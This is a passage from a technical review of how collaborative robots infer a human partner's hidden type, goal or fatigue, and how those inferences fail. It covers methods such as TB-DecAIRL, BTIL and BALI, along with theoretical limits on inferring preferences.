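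The "Dec" stands for decentralised. In a decentralised MDP, each agent sees only its own local state, although the local states together describe the whole situation. Earlier multi-agent methods assumed that every agent sees everything. This assumption fails when a person holds up an onion to inspect it, because the robot can't see the far side. In one trial with an earlier method, MA-AIRL, the robot inferred that the person would bin an onion, but the person judged it good, and both reached to put an onion back at the same moment.

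Dec-AIRL handles this by training with more information than the robot will have during the task. A shared *critic* uses the full joint state to estimate how well the team is doing, while a separate *actor* for each agent learns to choose actions from the local state alone. Engineers then discard the critic and load one of the actors into the robot. Over 2,304 states of sorting, the learned policy led to 27 conflicts of this kind, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL and 153 for Co-GAIL, another earlier method. The advantage was smaller on a real robot arm, where teams missed about one blemished onion per batch with Dec-AIRL and two with MA-AIRL, while pairs of people missed none.

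Dec-AIRL learns one way of working with one kind of partner. As a next step, Sengadu Suresh and colleagues suggested using rewards that depend on the partner's type.

### Adding types that change

The 2025 model by Sengadu Suresh and colleagues, TB-DecMDP, takes that step and also lets types change during the task. Sengadu Suresh gives the details in the 2024 dissertation. For a team of two, the main parts are:

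- *Local state.* Each agent knows the shared facts of the task and its own private attributes, one of which is its type.
- *Belief.* Each agent keeps a probability for every type its partner might be, and updates these probabilities when the partner acts.
- *Policy.* Each agent chooses an action from its local state and its belief, since it can't see the partner's type.
- *Common reward.* The team shares one reward, which depends on the joint state, including both types, and on what both agents do.

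TB-DecAIRL changes Dec-AIRL by giving the belief to the discriminator and to each actor, so the same action can earn different rewards with different partners. If the demonstrators speed up mostly when their partner is tired, the discriminator learns to give speeding up a high score when the belief in fatigue is high and a low score when it is low. The actors learn from these scores when to change pace.

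This is a single reward function that takes a condition type as an input. A fatigued sorter and a rested sorter both want the blemished onions in the bin, but they differ in how much they can contribute at the moment. The mixture methods and the box system instead sort people into groups that want different things. The engineers name the types in advance, and the training data include each demonstrator's type at every step, so the algorithm does not have to discover the types or deal with unlabelled recordings, as EM does.

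Types in TB-DecMDP change for reasons outside the model, so the robot's actions don't affect how likely the person is to tire. The robot therefore can't learn to prevent fatigue, for example by taking more of the onions before the person is worn out. It can only learn to make up for fatigue, although a factory would probably prefer prevention.

### How the published update differs from the filter

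The fatigue filter uses two separate quantities, the chance that a type changes and the chance of the observed action under each type. In the dissertation, Sengadu Suresh combines them in one function. Agent *i*'s new belief about agent *j* is

$$b'_i(\theta'_j) = \beta \sum_{\theta_j} F_i(\theta'_j \mid a_j, \theta_j)\, b_i(\theta_j)$$

where θⱼ is the old type, θ′ⱼ is the new one, *a*ⱼ is agent *j*'s action, and β makes the probabilities add up to one. F gives the probability of each new type for a given old type and action. There is no separate term for how likely the action was, so all the evidence has to enter through F.

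The two versions give different answers with the same numbers. Under the fatigue filter's assumptions, a worker who was fatigued and is now idle has a 91% chance of being fatigued, and one who was rested and is now idle has a 33% chance. With a 10% prior, the published formula gives 0.10 × 0.91 + 0.90 × 0.33, or about 39%, where the filter gave 46%. The gap then widens:

| What the robot has seen | Filter | Published formula |
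|---|---|---|
| 1 idle step | 46% | 39% |
| 2 idle steps | 73% | 56% |
| 3 idle steps | 84% | 66% |
| 10 idle steps | 88% | 79% |
| 10 idle steps, then 1 of work | 18% | 18% |

The formula responds more slowly because it doesn't update the belief about whether the worker was already tired a moment ago, even though idling now is evidence that they were. If F also included the probability of the action, β would correct the total and the two columns would agree. But the dissertation defines F as a probability distribution over the new types, so F can't include that probability.

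This may have made little difference in the experiments, because the robot did not use the formula directly. Its beliefs came from a small recurrent network trained on simulated episodes in which the true types were known. Sengadu Suresh compared the network with a classical Bayesian update over 100 episodes and found that their receiver operating characteristic curves were nearly identical. Such a curve shows how well a score separates tired from rested workers at every possible threshold, but it depends only on how the scores rank the cases. Two methods can therefore produce the same curve even if one reports 56% for a worker and the other reports 73%. A robot that speeds up at 70% would do so only with the second method.

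### The onion-sorting results

In the simulated sorting task, a correctly sorted onion earned 1 point and a wrongly sorted one lost 1. One member of the team tired from time to time and rested, and in the demonstrations the partner sped up to compensate. Sengadu Suresh reports these averages over 1,000 episodes:

| Policy | Onions sorted per episode | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert team | 64 | 64 |
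| TB-DecAIRL | 56 | 55.7 |
| Dec-AIRL | 45 | 43.2 |

TB-DecAIRL sorted 24% more onions than Dec-AIRL and closed more than half of the gap to the expert. Both policies earned rewards close to the number of onions they sorted, so neither made many mistakes and nearly all of the gain came from sorting more. Dec-AIRL had no belief about its partner's type, so it could not time the change of speed.

In the physical test, five people who had not worked on the research sorted onions beside a UR3e, a small industrial arm made for shared workspaces. Each did three rounds with the TB-DecAIRL policy and then three with Dec-AIRL. One camera followed the onions and another followed the person's hand. When the person tired, they gave a thumbs-down to the camera and stood idle, and the robot sped up. A few steps later they gave a thumbs-up and went back to sorting, and the robot slowed down. All the rounds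 succeeded, and Sengadu Suresh reports that TB-DecAIRL significantly improved on Dec-AIRL in sorting batches of 15 onions. The 2025 paper by Sengadu Suresh and colleagues also reports higher throughput in a produce-sorting task.

The thumbs-down makes this much weaker evidence for inference than it appears. If fatigued workers give the gesture 90% of the time and rested workers once in a thousand steps, seeing it once raises the filter's estimated probability of fatigue from 10% to more than 99%, so the robot is then following an instruction. A two-line rule, "speed up after a thumbs-down" and "slow down after a thumbs-up", might have done as well, but the comparison did not include one. Sengadu Suresh acknowledges that the tests covered only people who reveal their type voluntarily, and notes that other settings may need a robot that asks or probes.

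The participants were probably acting out the fatigue, because they followed the behaviour that the algorithm had learned for the human role, and 15 onions are too few to tire a person. They also all used the new policy first and the baseline second. Practice would have helped the baseline, while boredom or real tiredness would have helped the new policy. We can't tell which effect was larger from five people who all followed the same order. Having about half of them start with the baseline would have taken no extra effort.

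A faster robot may also make up for only part of the work lost when its partner rests. Sengadu Suresh estimates that a person sorts an onion in 3 to 5 seconds and that the robot takes 15 to 20 at its default speed. At the midpoints, a person sorts 15 onions a minute and the robot between three and four, so doubling the robot's speed while the person rested would replace less than a quarter of the lost output. In the laboratory, people often had to slow down or wait for the robot, which makes the robot's share of the work look larger than it would be on a real line.

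The demonstrations for TB-DecAIRL came from a simulation, although those for Dec-AIRL came from real people. The simulation was used because TB-DecAIRL requires each demonstrator's type at every step, and a camera can't record how tired somebody feels. In a simulation, the developers set the types themselves. They also set how fatigue affects behavior, so the results show that the algorithm can recover a pattern its developers wrote, but not whether tired people follow that pattern.

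### A guarantee with a doubtful assumption

The dissertation includes a theoretical result about how well the learned reward explains the demonstrations. If the discriminator's error for each of the N agents is at most ε, then

$$LL(X \mid R_E) - LL(X \mid R_t) \leq \frac{8|X|N\epsilon}{1 - \gamma(1 - \delta/2)}$$

The left side is the difference in the data's log-likelihood between the experts' own reward R_E and the reward R_t learned after *t* rounds. |X| is the amount of data. As training reduces ε, the learned reward fits the data almost as well as R_E does.

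δ comes from an assumption that belief updates contract, meaning that each change in the belief is at most δ times the previous one, where δ is a fixed number below 1. Sengadu Suresh justifies this by saying that Bayesian updating converges for networks of this kind. The fatigue filter does behave this way while the worker stays idle. The first idle step moves the belief by 36 percentage points, the second by 27, the third by 11 and the fifth by less than one. But if the worker then starts sorting, the belief drops by about 71 points in one step, which no δ below 1 allows. The assumption therefore holds while the evidence stays the same, but fails when a change of type shows up in the person's behaviour, which is the situation the model is meant to handle.

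Even when the assumption holds, the bound applies to the fit to the demonstrations and doesn't limit how often the robot misjudges a new partner.

### Hidden targets that real people change

An earlier algorithm, the Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL), offers better evidence that a program can follow changing mental states in real people. Seo and Unhelkar introduced it in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2022). BTIL learns policies directly without estimating a reward, so it is imitation learning, not IRL.

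In one of the two BTIL games, two players carry boxes to a flag, and a box moves only if both lift it. Each player's hidden state is the place they are currently heading for. If one player heads for the top box and the other for the bottom one, neither box moves until one of them switches. BTIL therefore lets the chance of a switch depend on the situation and on what both players have just done. In TB-DecMDP, by contrast, fatigue does not depend on the partner's behaviour.

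BTIL can learn from recordings in which only some hidden states are labeled. It fills in the missing labels much as EM does, while also estimating how players' targets change. Each guess uses events from both before and after that moment, and the later events are available only in a finished recording, not during the task.

To get true labels, Seo and Unhelkar asked 33 people to play with a computer-controlled partner and mark their destination on the screen as they went. They collected 66 recordings of the box game and 99 of a second game, in which each player carries rubbish bags alone. The table shows how often BTIL misidentified a person's current destination in recordings it had not trained on.

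| Share of training recordings with labels | Boxes | Rubbish bags |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 30% |
| 50% | 16% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% | 42% |
| Random policy, for comparison | 72% | 77% |

Cutting the labels by four fifths raised the error rate for the boxes by only six percentage points. The error rate was about twice as high for the rubbish bags, perhaps because a player who needs a partner's help with a box has to move in a way that reveals the target. An error rate of 30% to 42% is high for a robot that would act on every estimate, and here the people were only clicking buttons on a grid with five possible targets.

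The labelling method could also work for fatigue. Workers could rate their own tiredness every few minutes during recorded shifts, which would give TB-DecAIRL real demonstrations with partial labels. TB-DecAIRL would then have to learn to infer the missing labels, as BTIL does. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues object that BTIL's policies depend on the full state of the task, which a robot on a real line can't always observe.

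### When someone changes their mind

A change of goal can leave behind partly finished work that affects what the person does next. A cook who gives up on a salad, for example, leaves chopped vegetables on the counter, and some of them may go into the next dish. By contrast, when a worker's condition changes, such as by recovering from fatigue, the robot no longer needs to account for the earlier condition.

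The simplest approach assumes that goals change only at natural breaks. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, split a task into known subtasks and kept a belief about which one the person was heading for. During a subtask, the belief changes only through evidence, as in the box system. When the person finishes one, the program discards the old belief and simulates which subtask they would reach next. It then mixes this prediction with equal probabilities for all the remaining subtasks, in case the person chooses unpredictably. If the simulation gives three remaining subtasks 80%, 15% and 5%, and the prediction has a weight of 0.7, the new belief is about 66%, 21% and 14%.

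This scheme doesn't allow for a person who switches subtasks halfway through one, but the robot's error may not last long. In Lin and colleagues' model, a person who is 60% rational and has five possible moves makes the best one with probability 0.68 and each of the others with probability 0.08. If the robot is 99% sure of one subtask and the person starts making the best moves for another, the robot will consider the second subtask more likely after three moves. It takes longer when the same moves suit both subtasks.

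Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, addressed sudden switches between goals that share many steps. They used a turn-taking kitchen with 30 recipes, like the one in the work on critical decision points. The robot has a *policy bank*, a large collection of action sequences that would complete each recipe. It works in four stages:

1. *Track.* The robot keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions that might still matter, and adds each new action to all of them.
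2. *Detect.* If at least one subset fits a sequence in the bank, the robot assumes the goal may be the same. If none fits, it infers a switch.
3. *Filter.* After a switch, it looks for past actions that could belong to the new recipe together with the latest action. It drops the least general actions first, meaning those that appear in the fewest sequences.
4. *Plan.* It looks three moves ahead from each remaining subset and leaves revealing steps to the person, as the critical-decision-point robot does.

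In a demonstration with a real robot, a cook planned to make a berry smoothie but switched to a fruit parfait partway through. The cook had fetched berries and turned on the blender, and the robot had fetched yogurt and a glass. Then the cook put the yogurt in the glass instead of the blender. No smoothie sequence includes that step, so the robot inferred a switch and fetched oatmeal for the parfait.

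Ghose and colleagues compared the new method with a recursive Bayesian filter by Jain and Argall and with two methods that assume a fixed goal. Jain and Argall's filter has the same structure as the fatigue filter and multiplies a probability for each change of goal by the likelihood of the latest action. The simulations covered all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, with one switch per episode, and error-free episodes averaged 28.7 steps. When the goal changed, the new method identified the new goal sooner than the other three methods, made its last wrong guess earlier and was right more of the time. These results also held when the simulated cook had a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. When the goal stayed the same, the new method and Jain and Argall's filter both made their last wrong guess around the midpoint of the episode.

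The results with mistakes are reassuring, because a mistake can look like a change of mind. If the cook makes about 14 of the 28.7 moves, the chance of at least one mistake per episode is 77%. An ingredient that belongs to no plausible recipe can make the robot wrongly infer that the cook has changed their mind, and the robot then has to correct that inference.

It is less clear whether the improvement came from detecting switches or from steering the cook. The new robot detected switches explicitly and also steered the cook towards revealing actions, while Jain and Argall's filter used only passive observation. Testing a version that detected switches without steering would have separated the two effects. The real-robot comparison used one switch, with one of the researchers as the cook. The robot took 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action on a powerful graphics card, which is acceptable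 when people take turns but slow for two arms working over one conveyor.

The method also assumes that nobody can wait or repeat an action, and that its list of goals is complete. The first assumption rules out the evidence that the fatigue filter depends on. A cook who stops for a moment might be tired, undecided or waiting for the robot, and neither model includes all three explanations.

Some preferences change without the person switching from one predefined type to another. Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, use no types for tasks such as loading a dishwasher. They first train a large network on simulated people with many different preferences. The network outputs starting weights for a much smaller model, which chooses where to put each object. When the person moves something the robot has placed,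 such as a blue dish from the top shelf to the bottom, the small model immediately adjusts its weights, and the robot puts the next blue dish on the bottom.

In simulation, this robot placed objects more accurately at the start than a small model without the pretraining. It also performed about as well as a large network that kept retraining during the task, and used far less computation. Both results held whether preferences stayed fixed or drifted. Because the weights can take any value, the robot can adapt to a preference that no demonstrator had. But it learns from corrections, so the person has to notice and undo each mistake, which is harder for someone who is already tired.

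## When do a person's actions lead the robot to the wrong type?

A robot can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still infer the wrong type, because it compares only the types that engineers have supplied and relies on their model of how people choose actions.

### Two rewards that agree until somebody swaps the bins

Suppose a worker takes screws from two bins. In every recording, the left bin holds steel screws, the right bin holds brass ones, and the worker nearly always reaches left. The worker may want steel, or may want whatever is in the left bin because it is closer. These two rewards score the possible choices as follows:

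| Choice | Wants steel | Wants the left bin |
|---|---|---|
| Steel from the left bin | 1 | 1 |
| Brass from the right bin | 0 | 0 |
| Steel from the right bin | 1 | 0 |
| Brass from the left bin | 0 | 1 |

The recordings contain only the choices in the top two rows, where the rewards agree, so each recorded choice is equally probable under both rewards. A robot that starts with even odds still has even odds after a thousand recordings. If somebody swaps the bins and the robot has to fetch a screw, it has a 50% chance of bringing the wrong one. But if it first watches the worker choose once from the swapped bins, and each reward gives its favoured choice a 90% probability, the robot's belief in the reward that favours the worker's choice rises to 90%.

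Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite a result by Amin and Singh that generalises this. Watching somebody act optimally in a wide enough range of environments removes all ambiguity about their rewards except harmless differences, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. A factory can't provide every possible environment, but it can swap some bins. The requirement that the person act optimally is harder to meet.

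### Preferences and mistakes can look the same

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, both unknown to the robot. The planner turns the reward into a policy, so p(R) = π, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. Even if the robot knows the policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, it can't work out the reward from the policy alone, because every possible reward fits some planner. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

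A worker who always takes steel screws could therefore be any of these people:

- someone who wants steel and is good at getting it
- someone who wants brass and reliably does the opposite of what would get it
- someone who doesn't care and takes steel by reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two, even though they sound silly. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying the planner p to the reward R gives the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. The "reflex" explanation consists of the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is close to that minimum. The "does the opposite" explanation only flips the sign of the reward and has the planner flip it back, so it is about as simple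 as the sensible explanation.

A realistic account of a person is probably longer than the reflex one, because it has to specify their biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the realistic account is longer is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The earlier steps have been proved, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly.

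If the robot assumes nothing about the planner, then for any policy it adopts, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

The theorem matters little for a robot that only has to predict people, such as one that just needs to keep its arm out of the way, because all three explanations of the steel screws predict the same actions. It matters when the robot tries to give people what they want. A tired sorter who overlooks bruised onions behaves much like a sorter who doesn't mind bruises, so the robot can't tell from the sorting alone which type is right. If it infers a preference type, it will let bruised onions through as well, but if it infers a condition type, it will check the onions that its partner has passed.

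People regularly manage to judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which do not come from observation. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, since it rules out a person who reliably does the opposite of what they want. But it is too strong, because people's errors are often systematic, and a repeated mistake can mislead a robot whose model treats mistakes as random.

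A weaker assumption is that people who have agreed to do a task are trying to do it. Engineers could then record workers on tasks with a known goal, build a model of their errors, and use it when the goal is unknown. This works only if workers make similar errors in both kinds of task. The robot can also ask workers what their goal is, which requires the milder assumption that people know what they want and mean what they say.

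### Confident in the best of a bad list

Suppose the robot knows two types, A and B, and starts with even odds. The person takes an action with probability 0.02 under type A and 0.001 under type B. The robot's belief in A rises to 0.02 / 0.021, or about 95%, even though a type A person would do something else 98% of the time.

The problem gets worse with more evidence. Suppose type A makes one expected move with probability 0.90 and each of five other moves with probability 0.02. The person makes ten moves, four of which are unexpected for type A. Each of those four has a probability of 0.001 under type B, and the other six are equally likely under both types. The odds in favour of A are now 160,000 to 1, so the robot is nearly certain of A. But the person's behaviour should make it doubt A, because someone of that type would make four or more unexpected moves out of ten only 1.3% of the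 time.

Counting unexpected moves tests whether a type fits the person's behaviour, not just whether it fits better than the other types. The robot's belief can't test this because it only ranks the types on its list. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes beliefs about types as "no measure of truth". The paper extends a theorem from game theory which shows that the robot's predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the partner keeps a single type, that type is on the robot's list, and the robot starts with some belief in it.

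Even when these conditions hold, a bad first guess can have lasting effects. Albrecht and colleagues ran a type-based program in 78 simple two-player games against computer opponents, with the opponent's true type always among its ten candidates. It often identified the type within three to five rounds. Its initial beliefs still significantly affected its long-run payoff, because they influenced its opening moves and the opponents adapted to those moves. A worker who adapts to a robot's early mistakes could produce the same effect.

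If the true type is missing from the list, the theorem no longer applies. Albrecht and colleagues asked when a robot with wrong types would still finish its task. In one of their examples, the partner alternates left, right, left, right, and the task ends as soon as the robot picks the same side as the partner. Suppose the robot's list contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Both types are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" on the second step, so the robot succeeds by then. If the list instead contains only "right, left, repeated", the robot picks the wrong side at every step and never finishes, although it predicts success each time.

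Albrecht and colleagues call a list *critical* if it can trap the robot in this way. They prove that a robot with a list that is not critical is as likely to finish as one that knows the true types, as long as it only ever picks actions that the better-informed robot might also have picked. (This version of the result assumes that the robot doesn't care how long the task takes.)

Engineers can check the condition only if they know the true types, so they can use it with simulated workers but not with a new employee. The analysis also counts any finished task as a full success. This is a poor measure for preference types, because a robot that holds the box at a painful angle until the work is done would count as fully successful.

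While working with a person, a robot can check whether it has the wrong type by using a statistical test that Albrecht and colleagues developed. At each step, the robot draws an action that the suspected type might have taken in the same situation. It scores the real and simulated actions by how well they match the type's probabilities. If the real actions differ from a simulated sequence by more than simulated sequences usually differ from each other, the robot rejects the type. It can then try a new list of types or fall back on a cautious default. Albrecht and colleagues report that the test was accurate and needed little computation. But no test is very informative with only a handful of observations. In the earlier example, two unexpected moves out of ten would be weak evidence against type A, since a type-A person makes at least that many 26% of the time.

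### Estimating how well the robot understands

The rationality parameter β can also measure how well a candidate reward fits a person's choices. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had the robot estimate it together with the reward in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Suppose a person chooses ten times between two moves whose values differ by 1 under some candidate reward. If they choose the better move nine times, the best estimate of β is about 2.2. If they choose it seven times, the estimate is about 0.85, and if they choose it five times, it is 0. When the estimate is close to zero for every candidate reward, none of them explains the person's choices. To make the β values comparable, Bobu and colleagues scaled the weights of every reward to the same overall size.

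Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a cupboard shelf to a table. The robot's rewards had three features: movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people had to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the correct reward. When they had to keep the cup away from their own body, a distance that was not among the features, β was low for every reward.

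The method failed when the researchers changed the person's position. Some people steered the cup around themselves along a path that also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. When other people moved the cup along paths unrelated to the laptop, the robot correctly reported low confidence. The robot can thus attribute an action to a feature in its model when the person was acting on one that its model lacks. The mistake shows up only in situations where the two features lead to different actions, as with the swapped bins.

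A single demonstration could also leave the robot unsure of a reward it was able to represent. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The feature added up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the ideal movement under the robot's model was to lower the cup straight down and then slide it along. The model therefore treated people's natural movements as noise. All twelve demonstrations together were enough to identify the right reward.

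Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. After each push, the robot updates its weights θ (in this version they are costs, which it tries to keep low):

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, w\, (\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}})$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the features of the path after the push and those of the planned path, and α is the step size. The factor *w* is the estimated probability that the person was correcting a feature the robot knows. Ordinary methods set *w* to 1, so the robot learns from every push, even when the person was correcting something else.

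Another twelve people, all new to the robot, tried both versions. They corrected a cup that the robot carried too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the relevant feature, and estimating *w* led to a significantly better path (p = 0.001). In the other half, the two versions did equally well. Participants' ratings of unintended learning differed between the versions (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well the robot understood them did not (p = 0.46). This makes sense, since the new version disregards what it can't explain and never learns the missing feature.

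For a robot with four box types, a low β under all four would be a useful warning and could also justify restricting the robot's movements. But it doesn't identify the cause. The worker may want something not on the list, or may be tired or new to the job.

### Locked drawers, habits and small screws

The robot can also misread people when the right type is on its list, if it has the wrong model of how they choose.

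Robots commonly make the mistake of assuming that people had options they did not have. Suppose a worker takes the old screwdriver from the bench three times and never the new one from the drawer. If people take the screwdriver they prefer 90% of the time, the odds that this worker prefers the old one are 729 to 1. But if the drawer was locked, everybody would have taken the old one, so the three choices are no evidence of what the worker prefers. The opposite mistake does less damage in this example, because a robot that wrongly thinks the drawer was locked learns nothing from the choices instead of learning something false.

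Habits can also mislead the robot. Hoffman and colleagues noted that existing models leave them out, which can make a robot far too confident in its belief. Suppose a worker chooses between steel and brass screws. 80% of their choices repeat the previous one, and the rest are fresh decisions in which they pick the screw they prefer 90% of the time. If the worker takes steel eleven times in a row, the correct odds that they prefer steel are a little over 50 to 1. A robot that treats every choice as a fresh decision calculates odds of 31 billion to 1, and then needs to see eleven brass screws in a row to return to even odds.

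The remaining assumption is that people are equally reliable in every situation. Suppose a worker puts large screws in the right hole 95% of the time but small ones only 60% of the time, because small screws are fiddly. With β fixed at 1, the robot infers that getting a large screw right is worth 2.9 to the worker and a small one 0.4. It concludes that the worker cares about seven times as much about large screws. An equally good explanation is that the worker cares the same about both, and β is about a seventh as large for small screws.

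Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing the constant β with a function of the state. In terms of rewards, the probability of a trajectory ξ becomes

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{s \in \xi} \beta(s)\, R(s)\right)$$

The model uses only the product of β and R, so the robot can't separate the two from recordings of one person. Lerner proposes recording several people who share a goal but struggle in different places. If everyone does badly with small screws, the data are still ambiguous, but if half of them place small screws perfectly, the others probably care about the screws too and just find them difficult. This relies on the normative assumption that people given the same instructions want the same thing. In a preliminary check on a small grid, the method recovered the settings of simulated agents. Lerner did not carry out the planned tests on recordings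 of 88 people playing Overcooked, so it is unknown whether the model describes people better than a constant β does.

### How much does a small error matter?

Every model of people is slightly wrong, so it is important to know whether small errors in the model stay small in the inferred reward. With two options and Boltzmann rationality, the answer follows from a short formula. If a person chooses the first option with probability *p*, the inferred difference in reward is

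$$\Delta R = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Using the wrong β only rescales the rewards, which is harmless unless the robot weighs the person's preferences against something with a fixed penalty, such as the time it spends waiting.

Errors in *p* distort the inferred reward most when *p* is close to 0 or 1. With β at 1, a change from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the inferred difference in reward by 0.04, while a change from 0.999 to 0.9999 moves it by 2.3. This effect grows without limit as *p* approaches 0 or 1, so a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the reward, but only for choices that people almost always or almost never make. If *p* stays between 0.1 and 0.9, the error in the reward is at most about 11 times the error in the probability. Engineers still can't ignore the extremes, because actions that people almost never take, such as reaching under a moving arm, are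 often the ones that matter for safety.

Small errors in a robot's model of people can accumulate as it compares types. If the model makes each action look 10% more favourable to the wrong type than it should, and the actions contain no real evidence either way, fifty actions move the odds from even to 117 to 1 for the wrong type. More observation then only makes the robot more confident in the wrong type. But if each action is really twice as likely under the true type, the same 10% error only reduces the ratio from 2 to about 1.8, and the robot still finds the right type quickly. Errors that favour different types at different times also tend to cancel out. A rough model of people can therefore be good enough to distinguish types that behave very differently, such as workers who want the box on opposite sides, but types that differ only slightly require a much more accurate model.

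### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

A person demonstrating a task has to attend to several things at once and may neglect some. If the cup passes the laptop at 10 cm in one demonstration and 60 cm in another, either the person doesn't care about the laptop or they were busy keeping the cup upright. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature *i* its own rationality βᵢ, so the demonstrations depend on the product βᵢθᵢ, where θᵢ is the feature's weight in the reward. A product near zero could mean indifference (a low θᵢ) or inattention (a low βᵢ). Their system looks for these ambiguous features and asks about them.

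The system works as follows:

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People hold a feature steady when they are attending to it.
2. It compares this variation with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator did or did not attend to the feature, and picks the most probable set of neglected features. A language model first removes features that a typical person would not care about.
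3. It tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations with this in mind.
4. It learns the reward from all the demonstrations, giving the neglected features a low β in the old ones and a high β in the new ones.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and then up to five more. Asking about the features the system had picked generally recovered a better reward than asking about random ones. The distance to the table was a partial exception, because paths that handled the other three features well also happened to score well on it.

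Merker and colleagues then tested the request itself with twelve people and a real robot arm. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out the task as it had learned it so far, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. The reward improved by 0.021 with the explanation, but worsened by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). On this scale, 1 is roughly the gap between the best and worst available paths, so the improvement was about 2% of that gap.

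Most of this gain seems to have come from the fourth step of the method. When the researchers learned from the same explained demonstrations without adjusting the β values, the reward got worse by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they adjusted the β values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation was still necessary, because without it the robot has no basis for assuming which feature the person was attending to. People who had watched the robot often misidentified the feature it was getting wrong. The explanation did not significantly reduce participants' workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

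The study made the problem easier in two ways. The explanation always named the right feature, so participants never faced a mistaken question. They were also told at the start to care about all four features, so nobody was indifferent to any of them. The study therefore shows that people can fill a gap when the robot points it out, but it did not test whether the system can tell indifference from inattention in real people.

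With types, the robot would never ask about an unusual preference, because the language model removes whatever a typical person wouldn't care about. Another problem is that people's demonstrations can also differ because they want different things. In the box task, the horizontal position varied greatly because some people worked on the left and others on the right. A system that pooled their demonstrations might conclude that nobody was paying attention to horizontal position. Grouping the people first would avoid this.

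### Goals that are on no list

Another way to deal with a missing type is to work without a fixed list of types. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) does this for cooking with a system called BALI. The person states a vague preference, such as "something healthy", and starts to cook. After each action, a language model proposes goals that fit both the words and the actions so far, scores them, and drops those that no longer fit. The robot then looks a few moves ahead and picks an action that suits the likely goals.

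It can also ask a question, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled. It does so when

$$H(g) > C(t)\,\log n$$

where H(g) = −Σ p(g) log p(g) is the entropy of its belief, a measure of uncertainty, and *n* is the number of plausible goals. C(t) is the cost of interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls. With four equally likely goals, the robot asks as soon as C(t) drops below 1. If one goal has 70% and the others 10% each, it waits until C(t) drops below 0.68.

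Ghose and colleagues ran 967 trials with a simulated cook who made one of 30 recipes, none of which the robot knew in advance. They compared BALI with language models that chose actions directly, with a method that used only the cook's actions, and with GOOD, an earlier method that infers open-ended goals from dialogue alone. The table gives averages per trial.

| Method | Unnecessary steps | Best guess correct | True goal in top three |
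|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 13.1 | 56% | 87% |
| Large language model | 11.4 | 45% | 75% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% | 87% |
| GOOD | 13.4 | 57% | 90% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% | 98% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75% | 99% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 79% | 99% |

Combining words with actions and planning ahead removed most of the unnecessary steps. BALI's best guess was hardly more accurate than GOOD's, but the robot can avoid them by doing steps that several likely recipes share. Accuracy rose mainly because the robot asked questions, though only about two per meal. Ghose and colleagues report that with questions, the last wrong guess came within the first 6% to 7% of the interaction, which is hard to reconcile with a best guess that was right at most 79% of the time.

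A complete list still works better when engineers can write one. When the robot had all 30 recipes and a large bank of ways to make them, it took 0.12 unnecessary steps per meal without questions and none with questions.

The simulated cook never made mistakes or changed goals, so these trials did not require separating preferences from errors. The recipes were also familiar, such as oatmeal and pasta, which a language model can easily propose. It would have more difficulty guessing how a particular worker likes a box tilted.

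The evidence from real people consists of three trials with members of the research group who had not worked on the project. They said their actions aloud so the robot could follow them, and the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to compute at each step. When one person was making a smoothie, the robot began blending before it had fetched all the ingredients. It asked another person whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and correctly inferred from the answer that they were making a salad. It then poured oil into the bowl, which the person marked as a mistake.

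BALI's robot decides whether to ask a question based on entropy, which measures how undecided it is between the goals that the language model has proposed. If all of these goals are wrong but one looks much better than the rest, the entropy is low and the robot doesn't ask. Any belief over a list has this weakness, even if, like BALI's, the list can grow.

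## How can people be kept safe when the robot's inference is wrong?

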